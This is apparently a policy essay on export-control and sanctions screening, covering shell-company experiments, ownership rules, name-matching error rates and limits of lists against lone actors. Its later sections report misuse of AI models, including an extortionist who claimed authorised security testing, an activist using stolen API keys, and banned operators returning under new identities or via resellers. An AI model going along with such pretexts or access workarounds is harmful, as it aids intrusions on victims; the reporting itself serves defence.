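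|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7% | 11.1% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| FATF rules mentioned | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| Penalties mentioned | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Extra payment offered | 6.0% | Not tested |

Providers treated an apparently corrupt customer almost the same as a harmless one. They were warier of the terrorism profile, but more than one in twenty of those emails still got an offer of an anonymous company. Telling providers about the rules made little or no difference, so ignorance doesn't seem to be the problem. The threat of penalties reduced such offers in the United States, where the email named the tax authority as the enforcer. Abroad, where it named the FATF, the drop was too small to be statistically significant.

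The evidence on bribes is weaker than the study's summary suggests. Offering extra money made providers less likely to demand certified documents (14.2 percent of emails, down from 18.9), but offers of a company with no documents at all fell too, by a statistically insignificant amount.

About half the international emails and 77 percent of the American ones got no answer, which might have been a way of turning away suspicious customers. To check, the researchers wrote again under a new name to the providers that hadn't replied, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90 percent ignored that email too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. Another limitation is that the researchers never bought a company, and some providers might have asked for a passport before completing the sale.

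Tax havens were stricter than their reputation suggests. On average, a customer would need to approach about 25 providers in tax havens to be offered an anonymous company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. No provider in Jersey or the Cayman Islands offered one. American incorporation services were more willing to offer anonymous companies than providers in any country except Kenya, and only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the US sample asked for notarised documents. Since several tax havens and poorer countries enforce the standard, cost can't be the main obstacle.

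### The repeat, ten years later

Governments tightened the rules considerably after the first round. The FATF revised its standards in 2012, and Britain and the European Union promoted public registers of beneficial owners. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports the results when the researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 emails.

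The share of emails that led to an offer with no identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, and the share that met the full standard fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. Among providers that replied, about a quarter now asked for no documents, and roughly 49 percent, almost the same as before, failed to ask for proper identification. The paper warns that the two groups of providers were different and that the changes are small, so it is safer to conclude that a decade of reform produced no visible improvement than that things got worse.

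This may be partly because the new registers did not check what people entered. The British register, for example, included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". But an accurate register would not have improved the results, because the experiment measured whether providers asked for documents.

A shell company also needs a bank account to pay for what it buys, which gives banks a chance to catch what the provider missed. The researchers tested this too, by registering 12 real companies in places with different levels of risk and asking 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for accounts, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Requests with signs of terrorist financing were ignored and refused more often. *Banking bad* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) concludes that banks otherwise hardly distinguished between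 risky and harmless customers. They also hardly responded to how much money the customer would bring in, which suggests that staff were following a routine rather than weighing profit against risk. About a third of the replies that asked for more documents didn't specify that these had to identify the beneficial owner, so papers from any representative would have been enough.

### Chips bought through intermediaries

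Megaspeed, the best-documented recent case of an intermediary suspected of getting AI chips to Chinese customers, was a large working business, not a shell company. The Affiliates Rule would have restricted it earlier only if listed parties had owned at least half of it.

Even if Alibaba does own Apex Enterprise Solutions, which BIS listed with Megaspeed, the listing would also not affect Alibaba or its other subsidiaries, because the rule never extends a listing to a company's owners.

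The headquarters test in the November 2026 chip rule covers the unlisted subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but a seller still has to identify the parent, which is as hard as it is under the Affiliates Rule.

The same rule mostly avoids that difficulty by requiring a licence for five countries with a high risk of diversion. A seller doesn't have to work out who owns a Malaysian data centre to know that it needs a licence to ship advanced chips there. Ownership matters only if the buyer claims the exemption for companies with US headquarters, and then the buyer has a strong incentive to provide the evidence. The drawback is that honest data centres in those five countries now need a licence too, because other firms might divert chips.

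### Is the ownership rule worth having?

Tracing owners takes more work than looking up a name, even leaving aside errors in name matching. The US government's free combined list would no longer be enough, because it would not include companies restricted only through their owners. Gibson Dunn expects small exporters that relied on it to need their own researchers or a subscription to a commercial database. BIS replies that exporters should already be tracing ownership for OFAC. That is a fair point for a large company with a sanctions team, but less so for a small manufacturer that sells mostly at home and ships abroad a few times a year.

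Gibson Dunn also objects that the rule shifts the work to people who know less. BIS has embassy reports and classified intelligence, while an exporter has company registers and whatever the customer tells it. But an exporter needs to research only its own customers, while BIS would have to find every subsidiary of every listed party in the world. It would probably be best for exporters to trace owners and for BIS to publish the affiliates it knows about. BIS said it might publish them, as OFAC sometimes does.

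Some records are unavailable. Since 2022 Russia has let certain companies withhold information about their affiliates to protect them from sanctions, and China restricts the flow of corporate data abroad. AI companies that apply ownership tests to their customers face the same gaps.

Owners can also keep influence over a company after giving up their shares. In 2020, BIS listed a British aviation businessman over an alleged scheme to obtain helicopters for an Iranian military customer, which he denied knowing about. Kharon found that he had transferred several companies to relatives and associates before and after the listing, including one two days after BIS announced the Affiliates Rule. People transfer companies to relatives for many reasons, and Kharon does not show that any of these firms bought restricted goods. But under the rule, a company that a listed person sells to a relative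 is no longer restricted through that person's ownership, and the connection is at most a red flag.

In another case Kharon describes, BIS listed a Beijing laboratory equipment supplier in July 2021 but not the man who controlled it. A week later he founded a new company in a similar line of business at the same address, and in 2024 a German firm announced a distribution agreement with it. Kharon sees a risk of diversion but doesn't document any. The Affiliates Rule would not cover the new company, because its owner isn't listed and the rule doesn't extend to sister companies of listed firms.

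The rule is still useful despite these gaps. WireScreen and Kharon found thousands of majority-owned subsidiaries, so many listed firms hold their shares openly. Founding a wholly owned subsidiary is the cheapest way around a listing, and the rule would block it automatically. The experiments with providers and banks also support a simple numerical test. Staff who follow routines can check whether a figure is above 50 percent, but they did badly when they had to judge how suspicious a customer was, and the rule's warning about large minority stakes requires that kind of judgement. Exporters may do better than company providers, however, because BIS can fine them heavily, and the only threat that clearly changed providers' behaviour in the experiment was enforcement by the US tax authority.

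Axelrod, the former BIS enforcement chief, supports the idea of an ownership rule but has pointed to a drawback. According to Bacic, Axelrod said in a webinar that a listing that affects a whole corporate group may be harder to agree on than a listing of a single unit, since the Defense Department might rely heavily on another part of the group. BIS might then list fewer companies, and some of those it left off could be dangerous.

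Under the rule, the committee that decides on listings can exempt a particular affiliate, or all of a listed firm's affiliates, in the entry itself. An agency worried about one supplier could therefore ask for an exemption instead of opposing the listing. The rule's six weeks in force give little evidence of whether agencies would do so. BIS was still adding entries in October 2025, while the rule applied, and the long pause in listings that followed continued after BIS suspended the rule.

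## Screening customers against a list, and its error rates

After tracing a customer's owners, an exporter must check whether any of their names is on a list. Software does most of this checking, and it makes mistakes even when everyone gives a genuine name. It can flag an innocent customer (a false positive) or miss a restricted one (a false negative). Most of the evidence on how often each error happens comes from banks, which screen customers and payments against financial sanctions lists, but the matching works much the same way for a chip seller or an AI developer.

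### From a name to an alert

Screening starts with what the company knows about the customer, which is a name and perhaps an address, a date of birth or a registration number. Gaps in this information cause problems later. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, has assessed more than 150 of them since February 2022. Its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) describes customer records with a missing or placeholder date of birth.

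The software then normalises the customer's name and the names on the list, putting them all in a standard form. It typically changes capitals to lower case, removes punctuation and writes out abbreviations, so that "Ltd" matches "Limited". *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, used 17 such replacements for company names and 37 for addresses. Replacements can introduce errors, since "St." may stand for "Street" or "Saint".

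Names from other alphabets often have more than one accepted transliteration. For example, the Arabic name Abd al-Rahman becomes Abdurrahman in Turkish (Huyut 2026, *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*). A list may include several spellings of a name but not the one on the customer's passport.

Next, the software scores how similar the names are, usually from 0 to 100. The standard technique is fuzzy matching, which compares names letter by letter or word by word and allows for small differences. One widely used measure, edit distance, counts the letters you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. Some methods give more weight to the beginning of a name, and others sort the words alphabetically first, so that "Meyer Stephen" matches "Stephen Meyer".

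The company also sets a cut-off, and any score at or above it produces an alert. Suppose a list contains the invented name Stephen Meyer, and a Steven Meier applies for an account. Changing the listed name to the applicant's takes three edits: replace the "p" with a "v", delete the "h" and replace the "y" with an "i". The longer name has 13 characters, counting the space, so a simple version of the score is 1 − 3/13, or about 77 out of 100.

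| Cut-off | If Meier is the listed man | If Meier is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Alert (correct) | Alert (false positive) |
| 80 | No alert (false negative) | No alert (correct) |

The score is 77 in both columns, so no cut-off can be right in both cases. An unrelated Stephen Mayer, whose name differs from the listed man's by one letter, would score 92. A company with a cut-off of 80 would flag Mayer and miss Meier, even if Meier were the listed man. The Payments Association's *FinCrime Dynamics newsletter* reports that the FCA found some systems so sensitive that they overloaded staff with false alerts, and others that missed listed people because of minor variations in their names.

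Finally, a person reviews the alert. At a typical bank, as Huyut describes it, a first analyst checks whether the customer's date of birth conflicts with every date on the list entry, and whether the name is different or only spelled differently. Alerts that the analyst can't clear go to a more senior investigator. About 44 percent of firms told the FCA that they resolved name alerts within one working day on average, but over a quarter took three to five days. At one retail bank, transactions went through after the system had raised an alert but before staff had restricted the account. At another bank, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped the required escalation and missed a connection to a listed ship owner.

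### Why nearly all alerts are false

Restricted customers are rare, and this affects the reviewer's work more than the quality of the software does. The relevant formula is:

share of alerts that are true = true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts)

Suppose an AI developer has one million customers, 10 of whom trade under a listed name, and its software detects 90 percent of those 10 and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. These figures are hypothetical. The software would raise 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 0.1 percent of alerts would be true. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each alert, reviewing them all would take about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year.

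Catching more of the listed customers hardly changes this. Software that caught all 10 would produce one more true alert, alongside the same 10,000 false ones. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent would help much more, but about 99 percent of alerts would still be false. For half the alerts to be true, the software could flag no more than nine innocent customers in a million.

A developer could still find this worthwhile, since 99 percent of its customers would pass without delay and it would catch nine of the ten restricted customers. But if it refused everyone who triggered an alert, it would turn away more than 1,000 innocent customers for each restricted one it caught. Human review avoids that, although an analyst who has just cleared several hundred false alerts may well clear the next one too quickly.

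Published figures from banking are rough but suggest that most alerts are false. *Instant Payments*, an article in the trade magazine ACAMS Today, cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that up to 90 percent of hits in common systems are invalid, but the estimate is for transaction monitoring, which covers more than name matching. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, EU lawmakers wrote in their regulation on instant payments that the "large majority" of payments flagged in sanctions screening turn out to involve no listed party. Instant payments should arrive within seconds, which leaves no time for an analyst to review them, so these false alerts led banks to reject legitimate transfers.

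According to the FCA, 95 percent of the firms that reported automated or repeated screening had not identified any true matches among their clients since 2022. Every client alert those firms resolved was therefore either false or a true match that an analyst wrongly cleared.

### Measured error rates

Allen and Hatfield tested whether language models could match names better than fuzzy methods. They took 260 company names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with four alternatives: an identical copy, an unrelated entry, a variant with the same meaning and a similar entry with a different meaning. For example, "Havin Bank Ltd" should match "Havin Bank Limited" but not "Haven Banking Co." They ran the resulting 2,756 comparisons through four families of language models and several fuzzy methods, with cut-offs from 80 to 95.

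The language models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11 percent more of the true matches. Raising the cut-off for fuzzy matching reduced false positives but also caused it to miss many more true matches. The language models' results stayed about the same at every cut-off because they gave most pairs a score close to 0 or 100.

If the 92 percent reduction carried over to the AI developer with a million customers, its false alerts would fall from about 10,000 to 800, and roughly 1 in 90 alerts would be true. That would save analysts a lot of time, but the reduction may be smaller in practice. Half of the pairs in the test were true matches, a far higher share than in any real customer base, and GPT-4o, another language model, helped write the variants. The test also left out personal names and covered only ten countries, all of which use the Roman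 alphabet. Allen and Hatfield say that normalisation is less reliable for names transliterated from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, the most common original languages on OFAC's lists.

Language models are also slower, taking up to three minutes on average for 400 comparisons that fuzzy methods finished in about seven milliseconds. Checking a million customers against the roughly 3,400 parties that Kharon counted on the Entity List would take 3.4 billion comparisons, or about 48 years at that speed if done one at a time. Allen and Hatfield therefore suggest using fuzzy matching for the obvious cases and language models for uncertain ones. This nearly halved the running time without losing accuracy, and a full screening system could rule out many more pairs before using a model.

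*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources. Professional analysts had labelled the records in each pair as the same or different. Samples from this set gave the following results.

| Method | Pairs wrongly matched | True matches missed, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
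| Rule-based matcher | 14.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.6% | 6.1% |

OpenSanctions, which built the rule-based matcher, set it to catch almost everything and leave analysts to sort the results. The two language models made far fewer false matches but missed more true ones, especially where one record was in another alphabet or had a small typing error. These rates don't apply to an ordinary customer base, because the set contains only pairs that an earlier filter had judged similar or that followed from another match. About 77 percent of them were true matches.

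The FCA tested the screening systems that firms use. According to UK Finance, the industry's trade association, firms run an artificial data set through their own software to see whether it identifies the sanctioned parties. Where names matched the UK list exactly, 90 percent of the alerts correctly identified the sanctioned party, and where the spelling differed slightly, 75 percent did. The FCA presents these figures as evidence of how well firms find listed names, but they are shares of the alerts raised, so they may leave out listed names that raised no alert.

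The failures often had simple causes. Some systems skipped one-word names or names containing digits by default. Others stored titles as part of the name, which could push the score below the cut-off, or couldn't process names that exceeded a character limit. Several firms had to ask their software supplier why these names had failed. A company that bought the same software to screen AI customers could have the same faults without knowing it.

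Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, took 7,103 personal names from the UK and EU lists and made up 12,200 customer records, 1,200 of them for listed people under various forms of their names. He used a fuzzy matcher with a cut-off of 85. He also tried adding embeddings, which represent names as numbers so that software can compare them across alphabets.

| Form of the listed person's name | Found by fuzzy matching | Found with embeddings added |
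|---|---|---|
| Exact name, alias or changed word order | 100% | 100% |
| Typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Cyrillic name in Turkish spelling | 90.5% | 96% |
| Arabic-origin name in Turkish spelling | 69% | 74% |

The fuzzy matcher missed nearly a third of the listed people with Arabic-origin names because the bank used the normal local spelling. The matcher raises no alert in these cases, so no reviewer can correct the mistake. The customers are artificial and the spellings follow rules that Huyut wrote, so real rates will differ, but the gap between name types is large enough to matter.

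### A missed company and a wrongly flagged customer

On 24 February 2015, OFAC put the Slovenian software company SIS and its majority owner on its main sanctions list as narcotics traffickers. SIS sold apps through Apple's App Store. Apple screened its app developers against the new entries that day and found no match. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple blamed its software for failing to match "SIS DOO" in its own records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. The suffix is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd".

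Normalisation is meant to prevent this. With the letters in the same case, the edit-distance method above would give the two names a score of only 70 because of the three full stops, and removing them would raise the score to 100.

Apple had other chances to notice. The address in its records matched the one OFAC had published. Apple also had the owner's full name as an account administrator, but it screened only the people it classed as developers. It found SIS in February 2017, after improving its screening software. By then SIS had transferred its apps to two other companies, one of them founded days after the listing, and Apple kept paying that company for several more months. In 2019 Apple settled for $466,912. The legal maximum was about $74 million, but Apple had reported the violations itself and OFAC did not consider the case egregious.

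The best-known case of the opposite error also involved OFAC's list. In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez and his wife tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in California. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit bureaus, and the report carried an alert that his name matched a name on the list. A salesman told Ramirez that he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name. Ramirez later cancelled a family holiday abroad.

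TransUnion's alert matched Ramirez to two listed men and gave their birth dates, one in 1951 and the other in the 1960s. The same report gave Ramirez's birth year as 1976. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (9th Cir. 2020), the software compared only first and last names. TransUnion used at least one further detail to match other kinds of data, such as tax liens and bankruptcies.

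TransUnion had already lost a similar case, brought by a consumer named Sandra Cortez. In 2010 another appeals court upheld that verdict and noted that TransUnion could have compared birth dates. TransUnion instead began to require an exact match of first and last names, which cut its false-positive rate from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. At the Ramirez trial, it presented no evidence that any of its alerts had ever been correct. Exact matching was a poor solution because it would miss a listed person named Steven Meier if his entry said "Stephen Meyer". Comparing birth dates could have reduced false alerts with much less risk of missing people on the list.

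Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit reduced to about $40 million. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court did not dispute that the alerts were misleading, but it held five to four that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to outside businesses could claim damages for them. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but no outside business had received it during the seven months the case covered. According to the trade association ACA International, the later settlement covered only people whose alerts had reached a third party.

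A false match can cost a company more than a missed one, though compliance staff often assume the opposite. Even after its first reduction, the award against TransUnion was more than 80 times what Apple paid. But that award depended on a class action and a law specific to credit reporting, and neither would obviously help someone whom an AI developer turned away after doing its own screening. The dealership that refused to look further into the alert was not a defendant.

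### Who gets flagged, and what helps

False positives fall mainly on people whose names resemble those on the list. The Supreme Court noted that thousands of law-abiding Americans share a first and last name with someone on OFAC's list. Transliterated names can be spelled in several ways, and a company that wants to catch a listed person under every plausible spelling has to lower its matching cut-off, which flags more innocent people with names from the same language. Because many of the names on OFAC's lists come from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, customers with names from those languages probably get more than their share of false alerts. This follows from how matching works, but the studies above did not measure it directly.

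Comparing dates of birth greatly reduces the number of innocent customers investigated. In Huyut's test, sending every alert to an investigator would have meant investigating about 136 innocent customers for every 1,000 screened. A rule that cleared alerts where the dates clearly conflicted reduced this to 24. The rule tolerated small differences, such as a swapped day and month. A stricter version that required an exact match cleared no additional innocent customers, but it did clear 49 percent of the listed people who had raised an alert, mostly because Huyut had given half of them a slightly wrong date.

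Language models reduced the number of innocent customers sent for investigation further, to between 0.6 and 17 per 1,000, because they could also judge whether two surnames were really different. But they wrongly cleared around 2 percent of the listed people. All three models passed Huyut's planned test of whether they were nearly as safe as the date rule. He then discovered that 21 of the test customers had the wrong kind of birth date. When he left them out, the rule missed nobody who had raised an alert, and all three models failed. He recommends having software apply the date rule and language models judge only the names, though he has not tested that combination.

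The 2 percent loss among people who raised an alert is much smaller than the 31 percent of Arabic-origin names that never raised one. Therefore, improving the first search, for example by adding local spellings to the list, would probably catch more restricted customers than a better reviewer would.

Document numbers can settle cases that names and dates cannot. Smith and colleagues describe two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who have the same name and country. The rule-based matcher scored the pair 0.98 out of 1, although their national identity numbers and fathers' names show that they are different people. Registration and tax numbers can distinguish companies in the same way, and OFAC had published both for SIS.

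Details other than the name help only if both the list and the customer's record contain them. The typical record in the OpenSanctions data has only five details filled in. For the Entity List, the address is often the only detail to compare besides the name. Allen and Hatfield found that the language models' advantage in rejecting false matches was larger for addresses than for company names, which is encouraging for exporters. An AI developer that asks for only a name and an email address would have neither a birth date nor an address to check. Even a complete record won't expose a forged or borrowed identity, and no cut-off will flag an unlisted subsidiary whose name is unlike its parent's.

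Innocent customers can often clear themselves quickly if somebody tells them what the problem is. But the copy of the credit report that TransUnion sent Ramirez left out the alert, and a later letter about the alert did not explain how to dispute it. Huyut notes that from July 2027, EU anti-money-laundering rules will require "meaningful human intervention" when firms use automated systems to accept or refuse customers, and will let customers ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. He suggests that human reviewers check a sample of the alerts the software has cleared, because wrongly cleared customers have no reason to complain.

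## Lone actors and others whom no list contains

Even perfect matching software can find only people who are on a list. The committee that adds names to the Entity List needs specific facts about a party, and somebody privately planning a first offence has not given officials any. Tracing ownership doesn't help either, because a first-time offender may be acting alone. If this person asks for access to a hacking model, the check will correctly return no match.

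Lists have always missed people who act alone, but this used to matter less because one person could usually do less damage than an organisation. *Jihadist Attacks in the West* (Vidino and Marone, 2022) covers 118 attacks by 141 people in Europe and North America between June 2014 and September 2022. Vidino and Marone argue that the authorities have become much better at stopping plots in which several people communicate across borders, but that a lone attacker often does little that anyone could detect. Lone actors carried out every successful attack in the last two and a half years of the period. The average number of deaths per attack fell from more than eight in 2016 to little more than one from 2018, which Vidino and Marone think is partly because operatives linked to Islamic State played a smaller role.

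A tool that gave one person the strength of a group would make lone actors more dangerous. Guns already do this to some extent. According to CNA (2025), an American research organisation, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security judged in 2022 that lone actors were the most lethal domestic extremist threat in the United States, partly because they can easily get weapons. An AI model that does the work of several skilled hackers could have a similar effect, and its user would not need to recruit anybody who might talk to the police.

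### Known, listed and noticed

Attackers often turn out to have been "known to the authorities", but this may mean only that police once arrested them for something unrelated, so it does not show that a list could have helped. Far fewer were on a terrorism watchlist, and relatives or friends may have seen warning signs that never reached any official.

In 2019 the FBI published a study of 52 men who carried out terrorist attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015, independently of any terrorist organisation. According to HSToday, a security news site, 33 of the attacks killed a total of 258 people. The men were between 15 and 88 years old, and the FBI found no meaningful demographic profile. Police had arrested 70 percent of them at least once as adults, though mostly not for violence, and an arrest does not put anyone on a sanctions list.

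Security Management's *FBI's Lone Offender Terrorism Report* notes that about two thirds of the men in the study used firearms and that 69 percent of those had bought one legally. A seller who checked the names of these roughly 24 men against a list of barred buyers would therefore have found no match.

People close to the attackers often knew more than officials did. In a quarter of cases, at least one person knew about the planning or preparation. UPI (2019) reports that most of the men had relatives, acquaintances or online contacts who could have noticed troubling behaviour, and that more than half of these people tried to intervene or voiced concern. The U.S. Department of Justice calls such attacks difficult to predict, but thinks that reporting worrying behaviour early may prevent some of them.

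The U.S. Secret Service (2023) studied 173 mass attacks from 2016 to 2020, many of which grew out of personal or workplace grievances. Medill on the Hill, a Northwestern University news site, reports how many of these attackers had a police record. The table below compares the two American studies with counts of jihadist attackers. WaterISAC's *New Tracker on Jihadist Attacks in North America and Europe* (2020) summarises George Washington University data, and Dilanian (2019) reports French figures from GLOBSEC, a Bratislava think tank. Bertolotti's *Jihadist Terrorism in Europe* (2026) gives yearly figures for the European Union, Britain and Switzerland.

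| Attackers | Known to police or intelligence | On a terrorism watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Lone offenders, United States, 1972–2015 | 70% arrested as adults | – |
| Mass attackers, United States, 2016–2020 | Nearly two thirds charged or arrested | – |
| Jihadist attackers, Europe and North America, 2014–2020 | 71% | – |
| Attackers in 22 French incidents from 2012 | 97% | Nearly 80% |
| Jihadist attackers, Europe, 2023 | 75% | – |
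| Jihadist attackers, Europe, 2025 | 23% | – |

The 71 percent probably includes many people the police knew only for ordinary crime, since 51 percent of those attackers had a criminal background. The European shares vary so much partly because there were few attackers each year. Judging from Bertolotti's counts of repeat offenders, 75 percent in 2023 was about 9 attackers out of 12, and 23 percent in 2025 was about 3 out of 13.

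The French figures are the best evidence for lists, since about four in five attackers were already on one. But police mainly use watchlists to decide whom to observe, and listing these attackers did not prevent their attacks. Agencies also generally keep such lists secret, so an AI developer could not screen its customers against them.

European governments have no common list either. After the Berlin Pride attack, Euronews' *No EU-wide watchlist* (2026) reported that Europol, the EU's police agency, has no statistics on how many suspects member states are monitoring, because they don't have to share that information. Published national figures cover different groups, from broad extremist circles to people considered potential attackers. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, manages about 43,000 "subjects of interest". Bertolotti counted only 12 jihadist incidents in 2025 across all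 the countries he covers. Even if a developer could refuse all of MI5's subjects of interest, it would turn away thousands of people for every attacker it stopped.

A list of people already convicted of terrorism would be much shorter and easier to defend. Bertolotti reports that people with earlier terrorism convictions made up 3 percent of attackers in 2018, 27 percent in 2020 and 8 percent in 2025. Even in 2020, the highest of the years he reports, the list would have missed about three quarters of attackers.

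All these studies start from people who attacked, which makes prior visibility look more useful than it is. Police arrest many people who never attack anyone, and the studies don't show how many people behaved just as worryingly but didn't attack.

### What individuals have done with AI

The documented cases of individuals misusing AI are mostly about hacking. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data and extort victims. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic concluded that with AI, "a single operator can achieve the impact of an entire cybercriminal team".

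Anthropic did not name this operator. A sanctions list would have helped only if a government had already designated the person and the account was in their real name. Asking about purpose might not have helped much either, because the operator told the model the work was authorised security testing.

A list would have been even less useful in the spring of 2026, when one French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the activist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. The stolen material included about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions. The activist then used tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen data to publish a search tool that let anyone look up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name.

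The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model and bill the customer's account. Any screening would therefore have checked the keys' owners, who were innocent, and would not have raised an alert even if the activist had been on a sanctions list.

Anthropic reports that two undergraduates at a university in China's Hunan province were part of a group that targeted about 50 organisations. The group took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Governments rarely list undergraduates, so a check on their names would almost certainly have found nothing. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so a rule based on location should have excluded them, but they got access anyway.

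Loose criminal networks are also hard to list. Anthropic banned several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. At one airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. A government could list ShinyHunters by name, and perhaps some of its members' aliases. But the affiliates worked separately with their own tools, and customers don't sign up under the group's name. The listing would help only after investigators had linked an alias to a real person.

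These reports don't show how common such cases are. They cover only people Anthropic caught, and the company says it chose the most notable and novel cases.

### How much AI helps beginners

If AI gave amateurs little help, unlisted individuals would remain a modest threat and lists would miss little. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the change in what people can do because they have AI, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains. Most controlled trials of uplift in potentially dangerous skills concern biology.

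*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the hands-on laboratory skills of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, without an instructor, to complete tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

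Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with it and 55 percent without, but even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

However, AI users had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a disadvantage) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

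*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered difficult biology questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47 with technical backgrounds did longer programming tasks, usually one each, either with AI or without it. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Across both groups, people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

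The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study is less tightly controlled than Hong's because it had few participants, they knew whether they had AI, and a few found some test questions online.

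AI therefore helped beginners far more with knowledge and analysis than with physical work, which makes it more worrying in hacking than in biology. Hackers work at a computer, where a model can do much of the work itself. Anthropic found that the people directing some of the intrusions in its 2026 report may often not have understood the systems they were breaking into.

There is little controlled evidence on hacking itself. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed only one person, a skilled IT professional new to hacking contests, and suggests that AI made getting started easier. The criminal cases are stronger evidence, but they have no comparison group, and some of those operators might have done part of the same damage without AI.

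The biology results are also out of date, since both studies used models from 2025. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that, unlike with its older models, it could not rule out that its current models would meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. A repeat of Hong's trial with current models might find a larger effect, although practice with laboratory equipment would presumably still matter.

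### States and organised groups

Someone could accept all this and still favour lists, arguing that well-funded states and organised groups do most of the harm and are the ones lists name. Good evidence supports the claim about harm. In Vidino and Marone's data, the nine deadliest of the 118 attacks caused 77 percent of the deaths, and deaths fell sharply after organised groups became less involved.

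States have also done serious damage with AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributes a September 2025 operation against roughly 30 organisations to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of break-ins. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage operation that stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority and copied the mailboxes of drone component makers. Information like that may matter much more in a war than anything the French activist took.

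The activist got into at least 14 organisations, more than the handful confirmed for the Chinese group, but used newer models and attacked party and media websites, which are probably easier to break into than the targets of a state intelligence service. Still, the comparison shows that an individual can now run a campaign of similar breadth, if not similar importance. Anthropic argues that the main difference between criminals and states is now intent rather than sophistication.

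Lists are less effective at stopping states when the product is an online account. An Entity List entry can stop a chip supplier from shipping to a military institute because the chips need a buyer and a delivery address. Staff at the same institute can reach a hosted model through a reseller, and state-linked operators use networks of accounts under false identities. Anthropic's 2026 report describes one platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers, some with military connections, covert access to Anthropic's models. One project, planned for a military research institute, involved making a virus more dangerous. Governments list institutions of this kind, but the institute's name did not appear on the accounts.

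Lists therefore remain useful for keeping chips and other physical goods from states. But a careful state operator can get past a list to use a hosted model almost as easily as an unknown individual can.

### Watching what people do

A developer can monitor what users of a hosted model do without knowing their names. Users may reveal their plans in their requests, which puts the developer in the position of the relatives and friends in the FBI study. Anthropic says it disrupted each of the operations above, including those that ran on stolen keys.

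The main weakness of monitoring is that it often detects misuse late. By the time Anthropic banned the 2025 extortionist, the campaign may already have affected at least 17 organisations. A ban also adds the user to the company's own actor list, which has the usual weakness that people can change names. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the research platform in May 2026, the operator returned within days and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

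Some harmful work also looks ordinary. A Russian-linked buyer used Claude to find suppliers and handle orders for customers in Russia's defence industry. Anthropic noted that each request, such as a price enquiry, seemed mundane. A developer that judged each request separately could miss the scheme, even though the buyer's briefings to a director openly described it as a way around European trade controls.

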